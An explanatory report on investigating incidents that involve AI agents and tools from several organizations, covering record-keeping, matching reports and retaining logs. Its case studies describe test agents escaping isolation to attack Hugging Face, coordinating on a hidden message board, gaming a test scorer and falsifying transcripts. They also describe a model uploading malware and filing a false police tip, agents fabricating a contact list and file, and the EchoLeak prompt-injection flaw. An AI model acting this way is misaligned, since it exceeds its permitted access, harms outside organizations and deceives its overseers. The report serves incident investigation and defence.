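# Investigating incidents that arise from interacting AI agents and tools of different organizations

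## How one failure comes to be spread over several organizations

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model plans a step, the software around it performs the step and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process documents and, more recently, buy things. A company that uses an agent often does not own all of it. It may rent the model from one firm, access it through a second, read data from a third firm's service, and place orders with a fourth firm's agent. If an order turns out wrong, each of these firms holds records of its own part. Investigating the incident means collecting these records and fitting them together to work out what happened and why.

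Even noticing the incident can be hard. Evidence of it may be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of downstream applications, and no single actor can see all the signs (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

### What an agent consists of

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is the program that runs the loop, turning the model's output into actions, such as a database query or an email, and the outcomes back into input for the model. The scaffold is further software that gives the model particular tools, a memory or access to other services.

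A language model usually keeps nothing between requests, so on each pass through the loop the harness resends the instructions and the task history along with the latest result. This repetition helps investigators because it leaves copies of the same text with more than one company.

An agent's deployer is the organization that runs it for its own purposes, and its principal is the person or organization on whose authority it acts. A company that runs its own purchasing agent is usually both. When a software firm runs a shopping assistant for a customer, the firm is the deployer and the customer is the principal.

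### The chain of parties

The deployer sees the most, because its harness handles the instructions, every request to the model, every tool call and every message to another agent, and the deployer can keep them all. But it gets only answers from the other companies. It cannot see what a tool's operator recently changed, or how another company's agent arrived at a price.

Some deployers call models through a router, a service that chooses which host and which model will answer each request. A router can also substitute another model when the first choice fails. According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, the documentation of one such service, any error can trigger the switch by default, including downtime, a rate limit, an overlong request or a moderation flag. The response includes the name of the model that finally answered, which helps only if the deployer saves it. OpenRouter also stores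 metadata on each request, such as the response time and the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Investigators can use such metadata to prove that a request passed through and how long it was, but not to show that somebody ordered too much of something.

The model host, the company that runs the model, receives the text of the request and may keep it for a while. OpenAI, for example, keeps abuse-monitoring logs that may contain customers' prompts and the model's responses. The host cannot tell from such logs whether the deployer's software acted on a response. If the request came through a router, the host may know only the router as its customer.

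A tool server is a service, often run by another organization, that returns data or carries out actions when an agent calls it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to make such calls. In a sample call published with the protocol's July release (Model Context Protocol maintainers, 2026), the server receives the name of a tool ("search"), an argument ("otters"), and the name and version of the calling application, but not the reason for the search. MCP deliberately limits what servers receive. Under its design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the application that runs the agent.

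The last link in the chain is an agent that another party runs. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard way for agents to send each other messages and tasks. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) illustrates the separate roles of MCP and A2A with a restaurant whose manager agent reads the inventory system through MCP and asks suppliers' agents for ingredients through A2A. A supplier's agent may take several turns to do the job, call its own internal tools, and suggest a substitute for an ingredient that has run out. The restaurant sees little of this. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, describes the remote agent as opaque, meaning that the caller gets a card describing the agent, a task identifier and the task's states, but no access to the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The remote agent may itself rely on another router, another model host and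 more tool servers, so the chain can include more than five organizations.

It is hard to say how often all these links occur together. MCP is in wide use. Its maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits, though this is not a count of users. For A2A the evidence is mixed. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists supply chains, financial services and insurance among the areas of production use. Reid and colleagues, who consulted a selection of companies, found in mid-2026 that firms seldom connected agents to each other by design and kept their customer-facing agents tightly restricted. The Linux Foundation was promoting its own project, and supporting a standard is easier than depending on it, so Reid and colleagues' account is probably closer to the truth for that time. But agents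 also meet without anybody planning it, as when a customer sends an agent to a company's help desk and the company has to deal with an agent it does not govern.

### Logs, spans and traces

A log is one organization's dated record of events in its systems. Logs exist almost everywhere in software, but they usually lack context, such as where a call came from, according to the *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does. A span adds some of that context by recording one timed operation, such as a single tool call, with a pointer to the operation that called it. The spans of one request make up a trace, the linked record of everything done to answer that request across all systems involved.

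With a full trace, an investigator could follow a failure from the first instruction to the last delivery. Engineers routinely build such traces inside one company. Across five companies, an investigator will more likely find five unlinked logs or partial traces.

### An invented purchasing error

The following invented case involves five organizations: a buyer, a router, a model host, the operator of a stock tool, and a supplier. The buyer's agent reads shortages from the stock tool and orders the missing goods from the supplier's agent, which takes orders in pallets of 10 crates each.

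Until now the tool has reported the shortage as "10 pallets", which is the right amount to order. Overnight, the tool's operator changes the unit from pallets to crates, so in the morning the tool correctly reports the same shortage as "100 crates". That morning the buyer's usual model returns an error, and the router sends the request to a fallback model that the same host runs. The fallback model reads the number but ignores the unit field. The agent therefore orders 100 pallets, or 1,000 crates, when the buyer needed only 100 crates, and the supplier's agent accepts the order.

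| Organization | What its records contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer (deployer) | The agent's instructions, the stock answer "100 crates", the order for 100 pallets | The tool operator's overnight change, the error that led to the switch of model |
| Router | The error from the usual model, the name of the fallback model, token counts and times | The stock answer, the order |
| Model host | The request with the stock answer in it and the model's reply, if the host still has them | Whether anybody acted on the reply, which unit the tool used the day before |
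| Stock-tool operator | The change of unit, the agent's call, the answer "100 crates" | What the model made of the answer, the order |
| Supplier | The order for 100 pallets, its acceptance, the shipment | The shortage of 100 crates, the stock tool, the buyer's model |

Staff at the stock-tool company would see a successful software release that night, and the router's engineers would see a fallback that worked as intended. Only the buyer has both the stock answer and the order. Even the buyer could not tell from "100 crates" next to "100 pallets" that anything had changed since the day before, unless it had also kept the earlier answers.

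The organizations do not all have contracts with one another either. The buyer has separate contracts with the router, the stock-tool operator and the supplier, but none with the model host, whose customer is the router. The supplier has never heard of the stock-tool company.

Reid and colleagues list units, deadlines and status flags among the things that agents of different organizations may call by the same name but interpret differently. They add that a common message format does not prevent this, because two parties can fill in the same field and mean different things by it. In the invented case, the format even had a field for the unit, and the tool filled it in correctly.

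### Three settings, and the broken chain

Whether anyone can join such records depends a good deal on the rules that the parties share. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings.

Under *singular governance*, one organization governs every agent in the system, decides what to log, and can read all the logs. One example is the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which models from several companies work in one shared environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people. Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a fitting name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days. Because Sage ran the chat and the file system, it was possible to tell which agent invented the list and which one created the file.

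Under *federated governance*, several organizations run their own agents under shared rules that they negotiate among themselves or accept from a go-between such as a marketplace. Each organization can inspect only its own agents, but the rules can require all of them to identify their agents and keep compatible records.

*Open environments* have no common authority. Agents deal with strangers over public infrastructure, and a company can identify the other party only if that party has chosen to adopt an identity standard. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but an agent that somebody runs on a private machine has no comparable issuer.

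Reid and colleagues use the term *broken attribution chain* for cases where agents of different organizations have interacted and nobody can join the organizations' records. The chain breaks when the information needed to reconstruct events is scattered over several agents and each organization's logs, identity systems and monitoring cover only that organization. They consider the break repairable under federated governance, with shared audit logs among the remedies. In an open environment, even a complete log may not help, because no one can tie its entries to a known party.

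The purchasing error does not fit neatly into any of the three. The buyer and the supplier have a contract, so their agents are not strangers, but no agreement covers all five companies. Reid and colleagues also treat a company and the AI vendor that runs its model as jointly deploying one agent, so under their scheme the buyer, the router and the model host would probably count as a single participant. That grouping is sensible for deciding who should set the rules, but it hides two boundaries from an investigator, and evidence about the switch to the fallback model lies beyond them.

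### What happened, what caused it, and who is responsible

After an incident, people tend to confuse three questions. *What happened* covers the events and their order: the tool returned "100 crates", the fallback model answered, and the order went out. Investigators work out *what caused it* by asking whether the buyer would have ordered correctly if the tool had kept its old unit, or if the usual model had answered. *Who is responsible* depends on law, contracts and what each party had agreed to check. Two lawyers could agree on every event and cause and still disagree about who pays for the 900 surplus crates. An incident investigation, in the sense used here, establishes the events and causes, and leaves responsibility to managers, insurers and courts.

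Reid and colleagues make a related distinction between causal attribution, finding the agent that caused an outcome, and principal attribution, finding who authorized what the agent did. In their account, causal attribution can fail because the record has gaps, because the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or because there is no decisive step and the harm came from a combination of individually reasonable actions. The last case is an interaction failure.

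They attribute both the gaps and the difficulty of identifying the decisive step to record-keeping. That is surely right about the gaps, but better records alone seem unlikely to identify the decisive step. A perfect trace of the purchasing error would include the change of unit and the switch of model, both timestamped, and an investigator could read all of it without learning which one caused the error, or whether it took both. To find out, someone has to rerun the steps with one thing changed.

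## Recognizing that separate reports describe one incident

An incident that crosses several organizations usually first appears as several smaller reports. In the invented purchasing error, the buyer's warehouse complains about 900 surplus crates, the router's engineers note that a model returned errors that morning, and the stock-tool operator may get a question from another customer about the new unit. Each report has an ordinary local explanation, so each company can close its own report without learning of the others. Someone has to suspect that the reports describe one incident before anyone can join the records.

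Organizations can take a while to suspect that their separate reports describe one incident. In July 2026 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, about an intrusion there. The two companies realized three days later that OpenAI's own agents had carried it out.

### Four days from disclosure to match

The earliest agent action that Hugging Face could recover dates from the early hours of July 9. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11, and the company cut off their access on July 13. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that autonomous AI agents conducted the intrusion from start to finish. The company did not know which model the agents used or who ran them. It had informed law enforcement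 and was working with outside forensic specialists.

The agents came from an OpenAI test that used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well the company's models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they reached the internet and targeted Hugging Face to try to pass the test.

OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison's notes on a later OpenAI talk, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, list this contact under July 16. So the victim and the operator of the attacking agents were already talking, but not about whether OpenAI's agents were behind the intrusion.

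On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual calls inside the company's research systems. Staff traced them to an ExploitGym run and saw no connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI later concluded that the flagged activity had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI discovered its own role in that attack while investigating something else.

The next day, OpenAI's responders reviewed files from an account at another company, which the report calls only Organization 1. The files included Hugging Face credentials, which are secret keys that give access to accounts or systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two during its own response. It added that it had also found the same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of an internal OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told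 the public on July 21.

OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On June 27 an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through an internal software service, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5 responders found that agents had compromised the service, and took it offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand then that the agents had built themselves a message board, or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. People handled the signals as separate problems even though all of them arose inside one company, where no contract or competitor prevented anyone from connecting them.

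### How much each clue proved

OpenAI says only that the replaced credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. This caution is justified, because agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in publicly readable places, where an unrelated intruder might also have found them. OpenAI reports a similar case from May, when agents on a different research task used exposed Hugging Face credentials. It has no evidence connecting that case to the July intrusion.

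The hostname was stronger evidence. It belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research, and an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to leave that name behind at Hugging Face. But an investigator who finds a company's internal hostname among an intruder's traces might reasonably take that company for another victim, so the hostname alone did not show whether OpenAI was the source of the attack or a target of it.

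The Organization 1 account helped connect the reports because each company had found it separately. OpenAI found it by analyzing a file that its agents had stored there, and Hugging Face found it by following the intruder. The agents had used the account from July 9 to July 13, the same dates that Hugging Face reconstructed for the attack. Two unrelated intrusions would be unlikely to share the same credentials, hostname, account and dates.

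Hugging Face wrote in its July 16 post that its analysis had extracted *indicators of compromise*, which are traces, such as an address, an account name or a file, that suggest an intruder has been at work. The post lists none of them. If the hostname was already among them, a private question to OpenAI on the 16th or 17th might have brought the match three days sooner. There are good reasons for keeping quiet, because a published list shows an intruder what the defenders have seen, and a private question can do the same if the company that receives it turns out to be the attacker. Still, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on its own initiative on the 17th, which would have been a natural moment to ask.

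### Rebuilding the attack from someone else's logs

Hugging Face's own logs covered only what reached its systems. The agents had worked from elsewhere, in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that a customer of an infrastructure company had put online. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox. Its later technical timeline is based largely on those logs. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. To use the retrieved logs, Hugging Face translated their entries into commands and submissions to the test, then matched these with its own platform's records.

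Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, with fewer than three actions per cluster on average. The total is a minimum, since it includes only the actions the company could recover. It is also a poor measure of the damage. Fortune (2026), relying on Hugging Face's account, reported that most of the actions failed. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

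No team could read that much by hand in a few days, so Hugging Face had language models do much of the reading. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines, and reports finishing in hours what would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and check such a model before an incident.

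Dubach notes that Hugging Face later revised its wording on how long the attack lasted. The recovered actions span about four and a half days, but the agents did not enter Hugging Face's own systems until July 11.

The roles of other companies also had to be clarified, since a careless sentence could have attributed a breach to a firm only because its customer had left a service open or because it had published a test. The sandbox ran on the platform of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left a service open to anyone on the internet and that the platform itself was not compromised, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Hugging Face's timeline accordingly describes a tool hosted by "a user of a third-party infrastructure provider". It also clears the maintainers of ExploitGym, who had published the test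 but were not involved in running it at OpenAI. OpenAI likewise found no evidence of effects at Organization 1 beyond the one user account.

### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what its agents had done. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had posted on their main message board. Their findings appeared on August 26 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

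Hugging Face, working from outside, wrote of "the agent" in its timeline and inferred that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. The inquiry instead counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. From outside, 700 agents sharing their tools and discoveries could look like one patient intruder, and only the agents' own messages and reasoning could show otherwise.

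Repeated visits helped the researchers fill gaps and correct a misunderstanding. After a first report to OpenAI raised questions about how the datasets had been put together, the researchers returned to clarify them. After a second report pointed out that the material was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The researchers had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in a project, and they learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

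An obvious objection is that the company under investigation set the terms. OpenAI limited the scope to June 26 to July 13 and excluded the incidents in earlier training, the later compromise of its infrastructure, its own investigation and its repair plans. It could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private report, so the researchers paraphrased others.

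METR answers part of this in its report. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text says so. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

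The broad findings about the agents' behavior look solid, given how much of the raw material the researchers had. The exact numbers are less trustworthy because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, a small part of the activity was missing from the data, and some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. The inquiry provides no check on what happened from July 17 to July 20, because OpenAI's investigation was out of scope and the researchers did not see the company's report before it came out. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, among others, to validate key findings, but the public account of how the match came about still comes mainly from OpenAI.

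### When the affected organization has noticed nothing

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but in several other cases from 2026 the affected organization had not noticed anything, so it had no report to match.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet on July 23. By the next day they had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organizations. Anthropic notified all three organizations on July 27. The two it had reached by the time of the report had not detected anything.

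Another organization also had evidence of one of the three incidents. Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company. PyPI's automatic defenses removed the package after about an hour. Presumably PyPI treated the package as ordinary malware and Anthropic treated the run as an ordinary test. Nobody connected the two until Anthropic reread its transcripts in late July and sent PyPI the relevant indicators.

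In October, India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, reported the same pattern on a larger scale in advisory CIAD-2026-0049. Several AI providers had told CERT-In that their models, during research and testing, had accessed live systems of Indian organizations and read business records, some containing personal data. None of the affected organizations had detected the access. In every case, the provider found it in an internal review and came forward.

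These cases show that the absence of any record of an incident at the affected organization is weak evidence that nothing happened. They don't show how often organizations detect such incidents, because they include only cases that providers disclosed. An organization that caught an agent breaking in might have reported it as an ordinary break-in, and that case would be missing here. CERT-In also observed agents using the same exposed credential in separate operations, so an investigator who matched incidents by credential alone could mistake two incidents for one.

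The access doesn't have to involve a break-in. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented eyewitness account of a real, unsolved killing through a website where Philadelphia's police collect tips. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went into police records and the email announcing it went to a spam folder, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and Anthropic found it in its test logs only on September 28. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

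Nobody noticed for 72 days that an AI model had sent the tip, and the police learned of it nine days later. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the authorities criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Most of the delay came before the discovery, so faster notification would have saved at most nine days, whereas reading the logs regularly could have saved weeks. The police had little chance of finding out on their own because the tip looked like a message from a member of the public.

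Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a wider account of unintended actions by Claude, some of them on websites of US federal, state and local agencies. The report names none of the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic says that it notified each agency involved. The anonymity is reasonable, but it makes the report harder to match with other organizations' records. An organization with an odd, unexplained record from the summer cannot tell from the report whether Claude caused it, so it depends on Anthropic having found every case.

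### Which indicators to exchange first, and with whom

An indicator is useful if another organization can look it up in its own records within minutes. The specific indicators differ between a break-in and an ordinary business error, but the same kinds of indicator work for both.

| Item to look up | In the July intrusion | In the purchasing error | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time span, with time zone | July 9 to 13 | The minutes around the order | Busy systems always have something else going on |
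| Transaction number | No counterpart in the published match | The order number | Little risk if one party issued it and the other stored it |
| Credential or key | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The key with which the buyer's agent calls the stock tool | Several agents or people may use one key |
| Name of a system | OpenAI's hostname | The application name sent with a tool call | Many copies of a program can send the same name |
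| Account at another company | The Organization 1 account | The buyer's account with the router | Somebody else may be using it |

In a break-in, investigators should compare credentials first because their owner can cancel them at once, even though a shared credential is weaker evidence of a match than a shared hostname. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 to get credentials replaced, and through that conversation they found that their reports described the same incident. If a credential is long and random, the two sides can check for a match without sending it by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints from which nobody can practically recover the original.

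In the purchasing error, the buyer would start by giving the supplier the order number and the time of the order. The supplier can find the order immediately and confirm that it was for 100 pallets, which rules out a mistake in the supplier's warehouse. The stock-tool operator and the router would not recognize the order number, so the buyer needs to give them the time of the call and its own account or key, and ask whether anything changed shortly before the call. The tool's operator would then mention the new unit, and the router would report the errors and the fallback model. The buyer has to ask because it is the only party that knows both the tool's operator and the router.

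The first party to contact is generally the item's owner. For a credential, that is the company that issued it; for a hostname, the company that runs the server; and for an account name, the service where the account exists. That service may have the most useful logs, because it can see who logged in and when, which the two companies comparing their findings cannot. If strangers may have downloaded something harmful, as with PyPI, the registry can help find them. An infrastructure company such as Modal may need to pass the message on to its customer.

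Sometimes the owner is unknown or does not answer, as happened with one of the organizations Anthropic tried to reach in July. A national response team is then the sensible go-between. CERT-In had received disclosures from more than one provider, so it was in a position to notice overlaps that no single provider could see. But it can do that only if the providers give it the indicators as well as a description of what happened.

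### Stating an attribution that is still uncertain

On July 16, Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a freely available model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong. The attack came mainly from an unreleased research model that its developer was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had accurately said that it did not know, but its two guesses made the range of explanations look narrower than it was.

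OpenAI's description of July 20 is a better model because OpenAI states the link more confidently as the evidence grows. The replaced credentials showed that a common incident was possible, and the hostname and the account further substantiated the link. Readers can see the evidence for each step and dispute one without rejecting the others. Claims about motives need the most caution. Hugging Face rightly qualified its theory about stolen solutions with "as far as we were able to infer", since the inquiry at OpenAI later pointed to a somewhat different aim.

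It also helps to name the smallest thing that the evidence supports, such as a customer's account rather than the company that hosts it, or one test run rather than "OpenAI's models". On the first day of the purchasing error, the buyer can tell its partners that its agent ordered 100 pallets shortly after the stock tool returned "100 crates", and that it does not yet know why. If it said that the tool had reported a wrong quantity, that would be false, because the tool had reported the shortage correctly, and the tool's engineers would look for a fault that does not exist.

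## Securing the records before they are deleted

By the time two companies realize that their reports describe the same incident, some of the evidence may be gone. Anthropic could still find the false police tip in its test logs after 72 days. If a customer's agent had sent the tip through a model host that deletes text after 30 days, the host's copy would have been deleted six weeks before anyone looked for it. An investigator should therefore ask everyone involved to stop deleting records before asking them what happened.

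### What model hosts keep

The text that goes into and comes out of a model is often the most useful record outside the deployer's own systems, and the large hosts mostly delete it within a month. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for text that customers' software sends and receives. Both figures are maximums, so a customer who asks for the records on day 29 may be too late. OpenAI stores each response made through its Responses interface for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and the customer can download it without asking anyone. Under one of the stricter privacy settings, however, a response that the model produces in the background lasts about ten minutes by default.

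Anthropic's developer page *API and data retention* seems to conflict with the company's 30-day figure. It states that Anthropic retains no prompts or outputs by default, except for its most capable models ("Covered Models"), for which it requires 30 days of retention. Until Anthropic confirms which rule applies to an account, an investigator should assume that no prompts or outputs remain.

Hosts keep text longest when it looks like abuse. Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for seven years. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only if its classifiers find something suspicious. It then stores them for up to 90 days, and customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. For certain Anthropic and OpenAI models on its platform, Google logs everything and keeps it for up to 30 days. An order for 100 pallets looks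 like ordinary business, so a host that logs only suspicious prompts would probably never record it.

Some business customers also have a zero-retention agreement, under which the host stores neither prompts nor responses after answering. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company began keeping text from those models for 30 days on June 9, 2026, even for zero-retention customers. In September it lifted this requirement for eligible customers while it prepared a replacement, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under the replacement, automated monitoring continues, but the customer can keep the monitored text in its own cloud account. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system in which OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert.

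Such arrangements move the evidence from the host to the host's customer. That helps a company investigating its own agent, but it is worse for a supplier that wants to know what the buyer's model read, because the supplier must then ask a party with money at stake. In the purchasing error, the host's customer is the router, so any copy would presumably be in the router's storage.

OpenRouter, which routes requests to model hosts, stores prompts and responses only if the customer opts in, apart from some legal and abuse-related exceptions. Each host has its own retention policy, so a fallback to another host can change how long the text is kept. Customers can restrict their requests to hosts that retain nothing. If a customer does this and leaves OpenRouter's logging off, the customer's own logs are probably the only copy.

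### What to ask for, in order of urgency

Other records can disappear before the model text does. A tool's description, which the model uses to learn what the tool does and what its answers look like, can be lost when the operator replaces it. If an agent used Google's search service, its stored queries are kept for at most three days, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Hosts also cache some data for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests, but investigators should not count on being able to read a cache.

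The table starts with the records that are likely to disappear soonest. The order is approximate, since several holders publish no period.

| Holder | Record | Usual retention | What the record cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool operator | Tool description and answer format as they stood that day | Until the next change, unless the operator keeps old versions | Whether the agent had loaded the new description or still used an old copy |
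| Search service | Queries | Up to 3 days at Google | Which result the model relied on |
| Model host | Inputs and outputs | Often up to 30 days; none under zero retention | Why the model gave that answer |
| Model host | Reasoning text | At best as long as the outputs | The real reason for an action, since the text can be misleading |
| Tool operator | Calls and results | The operator's own policy | Whether the result reached the model unaltered |
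| Router | Errors, chosen model, times | OpenRouter does not delete activity logs on request | Whether the usual model would have done better |
| Issuer of keys and tokens | Issue, use and cancellation | Varies widely; the tokens themselves may expire within hours | Which of several programs used a shared key |
| Supplier | Order, messages, agents involved | Probably years for the order, less for the rest | What the buyer had authorized its agent to do |
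| Deployer | Instructions, code, settings, version history | As long as the deployer chooses | What happened behind the other companies' answers |

Tool servers have the least predictable retention periods in this table. OpenAI warns customers that data sent to an MCP server falls under that server's own retention policy, and there is no standard period to assume. The buyer should assume that the stock-tool operator's logs could be deleted within days.

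### Which record tests which explanation

If investigators request "all relevant logs", each holder has to guess which logs are relevant. Investigators can instead use *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) to choose which records to request. Drawing on accident investigation in fields such as aviation, the paper sorts possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and links each to the records that can be used to test it.

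System factors come from how people built the agent: its training data and feedback, training methods, standing instructions and scaffolding (the software around the model). They stay the same from one task to the next, so a single factor can cause a whole class of incidents. Evidence of them is in technical documentation, change logs, the standing instructions and the scaffolding's logs. For the purchasing error, these records would show whether the buyer's software ever compared the unit in the answer about stock with the unit in the order.

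Contextual factors are specific to a particular job, such as a vaguely defined task, an unavailable tool or poor information. The new unit is a contextual factor, and arguably so is the error that made the usual model unavailable. To test for such factors, an investigator needs the user's prompt, any text the agent retrieved, and details of the tool, including its version, its errors and its state before and after the call.

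The fallback model's mistake is a cognitive error, which Ezell and colleagues define as an observable flaw in how an agent notices, understands, decides or acts. They use the term without assuming that models think as people do. If crates never appear in the model's reasoning text, it probably failed to notice the unit. If they do appear and the model orders pallets anyway, the failure came at a later step. These inferences are tentative because reasoning text does not always match the process that produced the answer.

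In their scheme, investigators can test for cognitive errors using the model's reasoning text, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps. Outside the deployer's own systems, the reasoning text and the records of responses and actions are among the first to disappear. The scheme links prompts and retrieved text only to contextual factors, which seems too narrow, because investigators need the input containing the word "crates" to show that a model overlooked it.

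EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, shows how missing records can limit an investigation. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant disclose private data. Ezell and colleagues had only public information, so they could not determine whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway.

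### Agents that join while the task is running

Ezell and colleagues mostly describe one agent and its tools. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain, and they also consider systems whose agents change. An agent that coordinates others can choose its helpers during the task, and software can create temporary agents, so they want reports to cover both the architecture that the designers defined and the agents that actually took part. To learn which agents handled the order, investigators would need a record made at the time, because a diagram from the supplier's engineers would show only which agents could have handled it.

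They draw the same distinction for tools and autonomy, separating what the design allowed from what the agent used or did. In the purchasing error, for example, the buyer's agent was documented as running on its usual model but ran on a different one that morning.

Their list also includes the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task, the identity behind each tool call, all messages between agents, and everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory. It includes authentication tokens too. Recording these is risky because anyone who reads a valid token in an evidence file may be able to act as the agent. Recording a token's identifier or fingerprint instead is usually enough.

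Pustozerova and colleagues say it is still an open question how much activity before and after an incident a company should log. For an ordering error, the log could sensibly start with the last correct order, so that the investigator can compare it with the faulty one.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping a timestamped record of every change to the model, its safeguards and its access to tools. Their reporting template has the reporter answer the same questions for each system that may have contributed, and lets them mark dates and some figures as known, estimated or unknown. The template suits changing groups of agents better than a form with space for one "AI system", because some participants may be identified only after the first report.

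### Keeping everything and showing some of it

A complete record is also sensitive. An agent's software resends the task history with each request, so a single request about crates may include prices, employees' names and unrelated orders. Sidhu and colleagues want records complete enough to trace every step but also want companies to collect only what is strictly necessary, and they acknowledge that these aims conflict. Replacing names with codes gives only limited protection, because researchers have recovered sensitive information from data treated this way.

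The parties can avoid much of the conflict by deciding separately whether to keep a record and whether to show it. A preservation hold suspends deletion while the record stays with its holder, under the holder's access rules. Ezell and colleagues propose a default retention period that companies can extend when an incident needs investigating. Under their proposal, the incident report would contain redacted logs, and investigators would get fuller ones. They also suggest keeping logs longer from the outset when agents do riskier work, such as buying things online through a user's account, which seems to describe the buyer's agent.

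Redaction can remove important evidence, because whoever redacts decides what matters. The stock-tool operator might remove the unit field in good faith as routine formatting. The operator should mark every cut, keep the full version, and give the other parties a hash of it so that they can later check that it has not changed.

Pustozerova and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could attack a company to force confidential information into its incident report. This is a good reason to send extracts only to parties that need them, but it does not justify deleting the original records.

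### The European six-month rule

The EU's AI Act sets a minimum retention period well above the hosts' usual 30 days, but the rule does not apply yet. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Act requires logging throughout a high-risk system's lifetime and keeping the logs for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus amendments have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover. Pustozerova and colleagues write that the duty to report serious incidents has applied since August 2, 2026, well before the duty to keep the logs that such reports would rely on.

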